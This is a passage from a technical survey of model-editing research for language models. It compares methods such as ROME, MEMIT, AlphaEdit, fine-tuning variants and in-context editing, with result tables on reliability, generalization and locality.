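|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
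| No teacher forcing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Judge instead of partial credit | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Model decides when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

The largest drop for every method except GRACE comes from letting the model generate until it stops on its own. A model might repeat itself or go on to contradict a correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Teacher forcing also raised scores, but mainly after a change of prompt. With the bare prompt, removing teacher forcing left FT-M at 1.000 and lowered ROME only to 0.967. This is expected because a model that predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing will generate the same tokens by itself from the same prompt, if it always picks the most likely token.

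The instruction lowered scores when the evaluator cut the output to length. When the model had to stop by itself, the instruction raised FT-M's score from 0.202 to 0.528, apparently because it helped the model finish its answer.

GRACE and WISE were newer than ROME and MEMIT, but their scores fell furthest. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to false statements that the models added after a correct answer. That explanation fits WISE, which fell from 0.482 to 0.108 once the model decided when to stop, but not GRACE, which was already at 0.003 before that change. GRACE lost most of its score when the instruction was added and nearly all the rest when teacher forcing was removed. The few extra words probably moved the query away from the stored entry, so the edit never took effect.

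### Fine-tuning and ROME on single edits

Fine-tuning does much better here than in the original ROME experiments, partly because FT-M trains on the whole answer in the ordinary way. The table gives reliability in the realistic test.

| Model | Questions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | zsRE | 0.562 | 0.741 | 0.685 | 0.288 | 0.139 | 0.033 |
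| | CounterFact | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.797 | 0.478 | 0.521 | 0.013 |
| | QAEdit | 0.611 | 0.585 | 0.552 | 0.333 | 0.216 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B | zsRE | 0.441 | 0.608 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| | CounterFact | 0.733 | 0.866 | 0.887 | 0.431 | 0.129 | 0.011 |
| | QAEdit | 0.562 | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3-8B | zsRE | 0.706 | 0.820 | 0.803 | not tested | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| | CounterFact | 0.916 | 0.877 | 0.882 | not tested | 0.212 | 0.008 |
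| | QAEdit | 0.560 | 0.691 | 0.649 | not tested | 0.121 | 0.018 |

No method was best on every dataset and model. On QAEdit, FT-M scored slightly higher than ROME on Llama-2, nearly the same on Mistral and much lower on Llama-3. On zsRE, ROME beat FT-M on all three models, by 0.11 to 0.18. On CounterFact, FT-M beat ROME on both Llama models, but ROME did better on Mistral. MEND had the best zsRE score on Mistral, although it had done very badly after 10,000 edits in the MEMIT experiments.

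Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. ROME scored 0.691 for Llama-3 on the full set of QAEdit questions but only 0.556 on the random sample of 3,000. That gap is far too large to be chance, so something else in the setup must have differed.

On rephrased QAEdit questions, FT-M beat ROME on all three models, though on Llama-3 only by 0.576 to 0.570. ROME had better locality, meaning it preserved unrelated answers better, in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. FT-M on Llama-3 is an exception to Yang and colleagues' description of locality after single edits as consistently good. It had its highest reliability in the table, 0.916, on CounterFact, but its locality there was 0.138, compared with 0.845 for ROME. A developer correcting one fact in Llama-3 would therefore have good reason to prefer ROME, even where fine-tuning is more reliable.

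### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, one at a time. Each cell shows reliability first and locality second, in the realistic test.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.531 / 0.072 | 0.454 / 0.204 | 0.229 / 0.004 |
| WISE | 0.195 / 0.184 | 0.060 / 0.003 | 0.072 / 0.104 |
| GRACE | 0.015 / 1.000 | 0.018 / 1.000 | 0.022 / 1.000 |
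| MEMIT | 0.002 / 0.000 | 0.002 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.028 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| MEND | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | not tested |

Under ordinary question answering, reliability averaged 9.3% across the editing methods, and below 3% without FT-M. FT-M, which is plain fine-tuning, had the highest average reliability at 40.5%, whereas the usual editing test gave it at least 92.5% on every model. It also destroyed most of the model's other knowledge, and on Llama-3 it preserved almost no unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all other knowledge, but only because its edits hardly ever took effect.

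MEMIT works poorly when it edits one fact at a time. In further runs on Llama-3, it did best with all the edits in one batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time and much worse with larger batches. No method reached 30% on 1,000 edits at any batch size tested. Yang and colleagues also used MEMIT to apply five batches of 20 edits in sequence. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as they added the others, and each new batch worked less well than the one before.

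### What later tests confirm and dispute

EasyEdit, a software toolkit for model editing, added the realistic test in March 2025, and several teams have since used it or a similar one. Their results confirm that teacher forcing raises scores, but also show that some methods can still work after thousands of edits.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (*CrispEdit*, 2026) made 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured reliability both ways. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems, which was 73.5% before editing. All figures are percentages.

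| Method | Teacher forcing | Realistic test | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| UltraEdit | 61.9 | 20.0 | 73.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 | 76.0 |

Plain fine-tuning beats AlphaEdit under teacher forcing but does worse in the realistic test, where many of the fine-tuned model's answers are again a correct phrase repeated without end. AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not test, kept most of its edits, but the model lost much of its ability in mathematics. At 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit's reliability was only 0.3%.

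CrispEdit is itself a form of constrained fine-tuning. It removes from each training step the directions that would most affect the model's general performance, and it doesn't search for where a fact is stored. It made the 3,000 edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. The 80.5% somewhat overstates CrispEdit's performance, because it is the best result from seven settings that Ikram and colleagues report for this dataset. A stricter limit that they used on the other datasets gave 71.2%, about the same as AlphaEdit, but still without harming the model's performance in mathematics.

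*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports a similar gap on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After a long series of single edits, AlphaEdit's reliability was 0.91 with teacher forcing and 0.60 without it. ROME, MEMIT and FT-L, an older fine-tuning baseline, all scored below 0.08 either way.

Even an unedited model scores higher with teacher forcing. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% on the new answers with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it, before any editing. AlphaEdit raised the score without teacher forcing to 78.0%. Gu and colleagues also criticize using a language model as judge, because it may have to grade hundreds of tokens when the correct answer has fewer than five. With the editor RLEdit, 72.5% of answers matched exactly, but the judge accepted only 58.9%.

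Their own test makes the model choose between its old answer and the new one. The model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time after AlphaEdit but only 41.9% after RLEdit, little more than the unedited model's 33.7%. An edit can therefore change what a model writes without removing the old fact, which the model may still often choose when given both answers.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the usual test. *HoReN* (2026) drops teacher forcing but still cuts the output to the length of the answer and gives partial credit. *KLOD* (2026) keeps teacher forcing for its main results and adds a check in which the model writes freely. This check was still easy for most methods when it reused the edits' own prompts. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, four of the five methods tested this way reproduced more than 99% of the new answers on those prompts, but only 48% to 62% on rephrased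 ones.

In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests can also make editing look worse than it is, because they measure how models continue a text, while people mostly use models in conversation. They asked edited chat models questions that required combining the new fact with another one, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edit. On Qwen3.5-9B, ROME scored 65.8, MEMIT 60.8 and plain fine-tuning 49.6, while the unedited model scored 6.4. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME scored 55.0 and fine-tuning only 17.8. The edited models usually worked through the two facts step by step, as they did before editing. These experiments tested how far an edit carries over to related questions, not how many edits a model can take, so they don't contradict the finding that ROME and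 MEMIT collapse over long series of edits.

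## Ordinary fine-tuning with better data and a standard training loop

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the fine-tuning baselines in editing papers usually train on one bare prompt per fact, and when there are many facts, they finish training on one before starting the next. Two papers argue that these choices explain most of fine-tuning's poor results in editing. One improves the training examples and the loss, and the other changes the order of training.

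### Training on the answer, and on facts that should stay the same

In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) made two changes to naive fine-tuning. First, they calculated the loss only on the new answer, as FT-M does. For the false CounterFact fact "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo", this means training the model to predict only "Nintendo", whereas naive fine-tuning also makes "TextEdit" and "a product of" more probable.

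The second change is to add facts that the edit should leave alone, such as the founding of Crate & Barrel in Chicago. The full loss is

$$L(w) = -\sum_{(q,a)\,\in\,E\,\cup\,P\,\cup\,R} \log P_w(a \mid q),$$

where $q$ is a prompt and $a$ its answer. $E$ contains the edits, $P$ contains the same edits with random text in front of each prompt, and $R$ contains the unedited facts. Other editing methods already used examples like those in $P$ to improve generalization. The examples in $R$ are there to protect locality.

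Gangadhar and Stratos repeated the MEMIT experiment, making 10,000 edits to GPT-J. Each edit came with 15 random openings and 20 unedited facts, for 360,000 examples in total. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Training took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs. Each fine-tuning row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above. All figures are percentages.

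| Method | zsRE: reliability | generalization | locality | CounterFact: reliability | generalization | locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 99.9 | 98.9 | 21.4 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.6 | 91.7 | 32.9 | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Random openings added | 99.9 | 98.7 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
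| Unedited facts added | 99.9 | 97.0 | 35.6 | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

The final version clearly beats MEMIT on zsRE, with a combined score (the harmonic mean of the three metrics) of 62.0 against 50.8. On CounterFact the two are nearly tied, at 86.5 and 85.8. Adding the unedited facts produced most of the gain on CounterFact, nearly doubling locality.

Fine-tuning raised the zsRE locality score above the unedited model's 27.0, meaning that the model answered more unrelated questions correctly. Most of that gain appeared before Gangadhar and Stratos added any unedited facts, so the model had probably learned the phrasing of zsRE answers. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the edits left other knowledge unchanged.

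For CounterFact, Gangadhar and Stratos took the added facts from the dataset's own training portion. They removed any that appeared in the test, but the rest still had the same form as the locality questions. A developer without a ready-made collection of similar facts might see a smaller benefit.

The method also damaged the model's writing. The fine-tuned model scored 352 on the fluency measure from the MEMIT experiments, compared with 620 for MEMIT. Adding a little ordinary training on Wikipedia text raised fluency to 609 and lowered the combined score only to 84.8. Gangadhar and Stratos did not try to preserve general abilities such as reasoning, and they list this as a limitation.

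Results were weaker for single edits to GPT-2 XL. For these, the researchers replaced the random unedited facts with the 15 most similar ones they could find, which worked better. The combined score on zsRE was 51.4, ahead of ROME's 47.9. On CounterFact it was 83.1, well above constrained fine-tuning (66.9) but below ROME (89.2), which scored higher on reliability, generalization and locality. ROME has an advantage because its input identifies the words that name the subject, while fine-tuning needs only the prompt and the answer.

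Gangadhar and Stratos also raised the combined score on the 10,000 CounterFact edits from 86.5 to 91.1 by training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among the layers MEMIT edits.

### One edit at a time, or all of them together

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute fine-tuning's poor results in model editing to the training loop. Yang also led *The Mirage of Model Editing*, in which plain fine-tuning kept more of its edits than any specialized method but badly damaged the rest of the model. The usual loop in editing research, which they call depth-first, trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never goes back. Standard fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it goes through the whole set many times and uses a mini-batch of several examples for each update.

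Suppose a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, has to learn that the Space Needle is in Paris and then that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Rome. Both weights start at 0. The Space Needle edit succeeds when $a = 1$, and the bridge edit succeeds when $a + b = 3$. Both edits depend on $a$, just as facts in a real model share many weights.

Depth-first training sets $a$ to 1 and then turns to the bridge. The sum $a + b$ is now 2 too low, so gradient descent raises both weights by 1, giving $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The model now outputs Rome for the bridge, but $a$ is 1 too high for the Space Needle, which is as large an error as before any editing. Training doesn't correct this error because the loss no longer includes the Space Needle.

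If training returns to both edits, a second pass ends at $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.5$, and a third at $a = 1.25$ and $b = 1.75$. The error on the Space Needle halves with each pass, and the weights approach $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, where both edits succeed. Unlike this example, breadth-first training takes a small step at each visit instead of fitting an edit completely. With mini-batches, each step is also an average over several edits, so changes that would help one edit and harm another partly cancel out.

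To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues changed only the training loop, keeping the batch size at one. The table shows results for FT-M on 1,000 zsRE edits. Each cell lists the depth-first result first. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, including school mathematics, translation and a general knowledge exam.

| Model | Reliability | Generalization | General ability | Ability before editing |
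|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 / 99.7 | 67.2 / 91.8 | 28.3 / 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 / 100.0 | 24.6 / 83.5 | 18.1 / 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 / 99.8 | 34.6 / 77.6 | 25.4 / 34.3 | 58.5 |

They also split the 1,000 edits into five groups and tracked each group on Llama-3-8B. After depth-first training on all five in turn, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, with the other groups' rates in between. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for at least 97% of every group. This is strong evidence that later edits had been overwriting earlier ones.

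FT-L, the baseline that many editing papers use, stayed at zero on Llama-3-8B even with the new loop, because its loss is wrong for answers of several tokens. With FT-M, general ability was still far below its original level, even on the models where the new loop had raised it. Larger batches restored much of the lost ability and reduced FT-M's generalization only slightly.

Yang (2026), in a talk also titled *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, summarized the argument as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion." This is fair for long series of edits, but the two loops are the same for a single edit, so the loop cannot explain fine-tuning's weaknesses there. When Ye and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B with a plain fine-tuning baseline, the new answer spread to 92% of questions that asked the same thing about a different subject. With ROME it spread to 15.5%, and the unedited model already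 favored that answer for 10.4%. Adding unedited facts to the training data, as Gangadhar and Stratos did, addresses this problem, whereas changing the loop does not.

### Choosing which weights to train

FT-M normally trains a layer picked for a locate-then-edit method. Yang and colleagues searched for a better part of the model to train. In each layer of three models, they tried five options: the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP, and each of two weight matrices within the MLP. For Llama-3-8B, this took 160 separate training runs on 1,000 zsRE edits.

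Fine-tuning was almost perfectly reliable at nearly every location. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where to edit it. The choice of location affected the other measures much more. Training early layers or more weights gave the best generalization, while training later layers or fewer weights best preserved general ability. Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, reasoning that extra training examples can improve generalization afterward.

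Their general advice is to train the MLP's second matrix, the one ROME edits, in a later layer. They followed this advice fully only for Llama-3-8B, where they trained that matrix in layer 22. In Qwen2.5-7B they trained it in layer 6, and in Mistral-7B they trained the whole of layer 23. They call the method LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. It doesn't cap the weights, search for individual facts or use a special formula.

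### After 3,000 edits, and after 100,000

Yang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with six specialized methods on 3,000 edits, using the realistic test, in which the model writes its own answer. For every method, they added an end marker to the new answers, as standard fine-tuning does, so that the model learns when to stop. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, which scored 57.3 on general ability before editing. RLEdit trains an auxiliary network to produce the weight changes, and UltraEdit calculates them in one step.

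| Method | zsRE: reliability | generalization | general ability | seconds per edit | CounterFact: reliability | generalization | general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.23 | 23.30 | 25.67 | 9.90 | 71.90 | 48.47 | 19.30 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50 | 40.57 | 54.71 | 12.31 | 94.27 | 39.90 | 54.09 |
| RLEdit | 66.67 | 59.40 | 57.41 | 0.58 | 65.33 | 33.23 | 55.45 |
| UltraEdit | 34.93 | 22.67 | 55.93 | 0.22 | 68.33 | 31.20 | 56.85 |
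| LocFT-BF | 98.97 | 75.83 | 57.04 | 0.27 | 99.73 | 33.23 | 57.13 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability on all three models and all three datasets, including WikiBigEdit, which contains real facts from Wikipedia. It beat the next best method by an average of 33.7 points. The specialized methods' reliability also varied widely between models. For example, AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE was 64.5% on Llama but only 3.3% on Mistral and 2.7% on Qwen.

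Yang and colleagues then made 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times the usual size in this field. Reliability was 99.8% and generalization 57.6%, while general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. They did not repeat the layer search for larger models, because using either the same layer number or the same relative depth as in the 7B model worked well. In their tests on smaller models, RLEdit and UltraEdit sharply reduced general ability beyond 20,000 edits.

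LocFT-BF lost on generalization in three of the nine comparisons. On CounterFact it scored 33.23 with Llama, against MEMIT's 48.47, and 11.77 with Qwen, against MEMIT's 40.90. MEMIT had ruined the Llama model's general ability by then, so few developers would choose it for its better generalization. But AlphaEdit also generalized better than LocFT-BF on Llama, with little harm to the model's general ability.

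Yang and colleagues reply that CounterFact's "rephrased" prompts in their test are the original prompts with irrelevant text in front. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train on prompts with random text in front, while LocFT-BF had been trained only on the bare prompt. When they trained LocFT-BF with five such prompts per edit, its generalization score rose to 50.93 on Llama and 44.90 on Qwen, above both other methods. This answers the objection for CounterFact, but the explanation does not apply to the remaining case where LocFT-BF scored lower, which was against UltraEdit and RLEdit with Qwen on WikiBigEdit.

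Another of their results suggests that the test is only part of the explanation, even for CounterFact. When they reran LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning library, generalization on Llama rose from 33.23 to 71.53. They suggest this is because the library averages the loss over tokens, while their own code averages it over examples. But the two averages differ only when answers vary in length, and the *KLOD* researchers counted just 40 answers of more than one token among 3,000 CounterFact edits. Something else in the software probably caused most of the increase, which is larger than the gap between LocFT-BF and any rival in that column.

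### Does returning to old edits change the task?

Sequential editing is meant to simulate a stream of corrections, where later edits are not yet available when earlier ones are made. LocFT-BF instead had access to all 3,000 edits from the start and trained on them for 25 passes. *KLOD* therefore describes breadth-first training as joint optimization of the full set and distinguishes it from online editing.

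Other researchers defend the stricter version of the task, in which edits are made one at a time. *HiEdit* (2026), which presents a method for long series of edits, applies 8,000 edits this way and calls it more practical and more challenging than applying them in groups of 20 or 100. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) leaves several methods out of its main comparison because they cannot update exactly one fact per step.

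Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time. If they do, a developer can add each new edit to the list and fine-tune again on all of them, or wait to collect a small batch. They consider both options practical because the training is so light, but report no experiments with either.

Based on the reported timings of 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining with LocFT-BF from the start after each of 3,000 edits would take roughly 14 days, compared with about 10 hours for AlphaEdit. Retraining only after every 100 edits would cut the LocFT-BF total to about three and a half hours. LocFT-BF is therefore practical when edits can wait for a batch, but applying each one immediately would take too long unless training can continue from the previous version with far fewer passes.

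So breadth-first training changes the task, but mostly by dropping a requirement that many developers do not have. Someone who corrects a model every night has all of that day's edits at once and can easily keep the old ones. Keeping old edits is also fair, since AlphaEdit uses information about earlier edits to avoid disturbing them. The comparison is less fair in that LocFT-BF could revisit every edit, while the other methods worked through theirs in sequence. Gangadhar and Stratos avoided this problem by comparing their method with MEMIT on a single large batch, the setting MEMIT was designed for.

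Fine-tuning can also work on a stream of edits if it includes some training on earlier ones. The method of Jung and colleagues makes one edit at a time, training on three stored earlier edits alongside each new one. It also trains on general examples of good and bad answers, and keeps each update away from directions that earlier edits used. After about 3,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its reliability without teacher forcing was 83%, compared with 60% for AlphaEdit.

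### Damage to similar facts

Yang and colleagues replaced the locality metric with tests of general ability, which they consider a more direct and rigorous check for damage to unrelated knowledge. *KLOD* reran LocFT-BF with the original code and published settings. It measured locality as how often the model's predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same after 3,000 edits.

| Method on Llama-3-8B | zsRE: generalization | locality | general ability | CounterFact: generalization | locality | general ability |
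|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.3 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.8 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 89.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 86.9 | 86.5 | 61.4 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

General ability is a poor substitute for a direct measure of locality. On zsRE, LocFT-BF left general ability unchanged at 62.1 but changed nearly half of the model's predictions on unrelated questions. On CounterFact, where the locality questions concern subjects similar to the edited ones, it changed almost all of them. AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact, but still not well.

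General ability also fell by 20 points after the CounterFact edits, although Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss on the same model and dataset. The two descriptions of the method do not explain this difference.

KLOD keeps the breadth-first loop and the choice of layer but changes the loss. Ordinary training keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer, however high it already is, and ignores what happens to all other words. If $p$ is the probability of an answer token, KLOD replaces that loss with

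$$\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

which is zero once $p$ reaches $\alpha$, set to 0.85. A second term preserves the proportions among the other tokens. If the model originally gave "Seattle" 0.6, "Tacoma" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1, an ideal edit would raise "Paris" to 0.85 and leave "Seattle" at 0.10 and "Tacoma" at 0.05, still two to one. A third term keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the original.

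On CounterFact, the stopping point alone raised locality only from 1.9 to 2.0. Most of the improvement came from the terms that preserve other probabilities. Generalization on Llama was lower than with LocFT-BF, and more than half of the predictions on similar subjects still changed (locality 44.8). On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD improved both measures, but locality reached only 29.5.

### How much tuning a baseline should get

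Yang and colleagues needed 160 training runs to choose a layer, so their method hardly looks like a simple baseline. Their search also used data much like the test data. They chose the layers on zsRE and then drew test edits from it, and three of the five benchmarks in their general ability score had guided the choice. *KLOD* instead chose its new settings on 500 zsRE edits that were kept out of the test.

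This cannot explain the lead in reliability, because almost any layer would have produced that lead, but it may have helped with generalization and general ability. Yang and colleagues respond by testing the locations they had already chosen on other data. On 930 medical edits, reliability was at least 98% with all three models, and general ability stayed within about 3.4 points of its original level. They also applied their general rule, without a new search, to a model with a different architecture and 1,000 edits from QAEdit. Reliability was 96.3%, and general ability fell from 47.1 to 45.6, but generalization was only 40.7%.

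Yang and colleagues tuned the rival methods less, adjusting the batch size for each one but otherwise keeping its official settings, which may suit some models badly. Ye and colleagues show how much such settings can matter. Many locate-then-edit methods inherited a learning rate of 0.5 from ROME and MEMIT for the step that computes a fact's new value. With the rate lowered to 0.01, MEMIT beat MEMIT-LTI, a variant that some of the same researchers had earlier designed to reduce overfitting. AlphaEdit also inherited the 0.5 rate, so its near-total failure on Mistral and Qwen may be due more to the settings than to the method.

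Researchers should therefore tune a baseline as much as the method it competes with, and tune both on data outside the test set. LocFT-BF remains simple to use after tuning, since the final procedure still trains one part of one layer in the ordinary way. But its scores are the result of a search, and a fair comparison would include a similar search for AlphaEdit. The experiment that raised FT-M from 75.3% to 99.7% by changing only the training loop is cleaner evidence for fine-tuning.

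Even the restriction to one layer is not always necessary. Yang and colleagues also used LlamaFactory to train all the weights at once, but rejected this as too destructive, which it was on Llama and Mistral. After the zsRE edits, general ability fell from 57.3 to 40.4 on Llama and to 16.1 on Mistral. But on Qwen, general ability rose slightly, from 58.5 to 59.1, and generalization was 84.7%, compared with 75.7% for LocFT-BF in the same software.

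Model-editing researchers have been slow to adopt the stronger baseline. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues used FT-L, which kept 3.5% of its edits on Llama. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) trains a new LoRA module on each edit and merges it into the model before the next, and reports that this baseline degrades rapidly. A strictly one-by-one test may require such a loop, but a fairer baseline would at least rehearse a few old edits, as Jung and colleagues' own method does.

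## Stating the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing puts the new fact in front of each question and, unlike the editing methods compared so far, doesn't change the model's weights. It takes almost no work, and the fact can have any form, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) gives as an advantage over MEMIT. It also does well at changing the other answers that depend on the new fact, which the usual three scores don't measure.

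### How one edit should spread

Andrew Stanton, who created the film *WALL-E*, works for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville, California. Suppose an edit makes the University of Glasgow his employer. His colleagues and his place of work should then change too, but his date of birth should not. The question "In which city is the headquarters of Andrew Stanton's employer?" now takes two steps:

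1. Stanton's employer is the University of Glasgow. This comes from the edit.
2. The University of Glasgow is in Glasgow. The model knew this already.

A model that names the right employer but still answers "Emeryville" has learned the new fact but not its consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and built the RippleEdits benchmark to test for them.

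They took facts from Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object triples. The dataset has 2,000 recent facts, which older models could not have learned, 1,000 facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. For the random and popular subjects, they swapped in a wrong object of the same type, such as London for the capital of France. They wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, which generated about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The questions cover six criteria, illustrated here by an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

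- **Logical generalization:** Prince is now also Carminowe's brother.
- **Compositionality I:** the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- **Compositionality II:** the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a new brother.
- **Subject aliasing:** so does Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name.
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother is still the same person.

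### Where the prompt beat ROME

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. As a baseline, they stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". They also tried this baseline on GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion parameters.

The sentence scored best overall, beating ROME by an average of more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). The table gives some of the results, in percent.

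| Edits and criterion | GPT-NeoX: ROME | GPT-NeoX: prompt | LLaMA: ROME | LLaMA: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of all six | 58.3 | 81.0 | 48.7 | 82.5 |
| Random, logical generalization | 61.6 | 78.6 | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Random, relation specificity | 50.7 | 61.9 | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular, relation specificity | 50.8 | 74.4 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Recent, compositionality I | 54.3 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 74.8 |

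Prompting with the new fact had its largest lead in the table on relation specificity for popular subjects in LLaMA, where ROME often damaged other facts about the subject. No method could lead by much on subject aliasing, since all of them scored at least 86.8%. On recent facts in GPT-NeoX, prompting scored far below ROME on compositionality I.

Model size alone doesn't explain when the prompt works. LLaMA did about as well as the much larger GPT-3 on recent and popular facts. GPT-3 scored only 33.3% on logical generalization for recent facts and 31.0% for popular ones. In a sample of answers on this criterion, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA.

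Cohen and colleagues did not report the prompt's scores for GPT-2 XL or GPT-J because they could test at most a fifth of the edits on those models. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) later tested the prompt on GPT-J, mainly with popular subjects. It scored 26.1%, well behind ROME (48.4%) and MEMIT (50.2%). On Vicuna-7B, a chat model built from LLaMA, the prompt scored 82.0% and ROME 68.7%. The prompt's advantage therefore seems to require a model that is reasonably good at using information in its context.

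RippleEdits also favors the prompt because it doesn't test whether the new answer spreads to similar subjects. Such spreading is the plain prompt's main weakness. RippleEdits counts only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand, which is reasonable.

### Adding examples of what to change and what to keep

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, measured this weakness with CounterFact's locality questions. They compared the bare new fact with their own method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts 32 worked examples in front of it. Each example states some other new fact, asks a question and gives the right answer. There are three kinds:

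- **Copy** examples ask for the new fact in its original wording.
- **Update** examples ask for it in different words.
- **Retain** examples ask about something else, and the old answer stays.

A small sentence encoder picks the examples most similar to the fact being edited. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
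|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Plain fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J | New fact only | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| OPT-175B | New fact only | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
| OPT-175B | IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

With only the new fact in the prompt, GPT-J tended to repeat it where it didn't belong. If the prompt puts the Space Needle in Paris, the model may put other Seattle landmarks there too. Locality was even lower on OPT-175B, a larger open model from Meta. Adding the examples to the prompt fixed most of the problem and brought GPT-J close to ROME without changing any weights.

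Removing the retain examples had the largest effect, lowering GPT-J's locality from 77.0 to 11.5. Choosing examples at random instead of by similarity lowered locality to 45.0. Removing the update examples lowered generalization from 95.2 to 73.8, while removing the copy examples made little difference. Zheng and colleagues took the examples from CounterFact's training portion, so the benefit might be smaller on other datasets, as with the unedited facts that Gangadhar and Stratos added.

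ROME's edits spread to other facts about the same subject. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the new answer was not clearly more probable after the edited relation than after other relations of that subject. By their stricter threshold, this happened in 24.1% of cases for ROME, 1.0% for the bare prompt and 1.7% for IKE. This fits ROME's low scores on relation specificity in RippleEdits.

### Questions that take several steps

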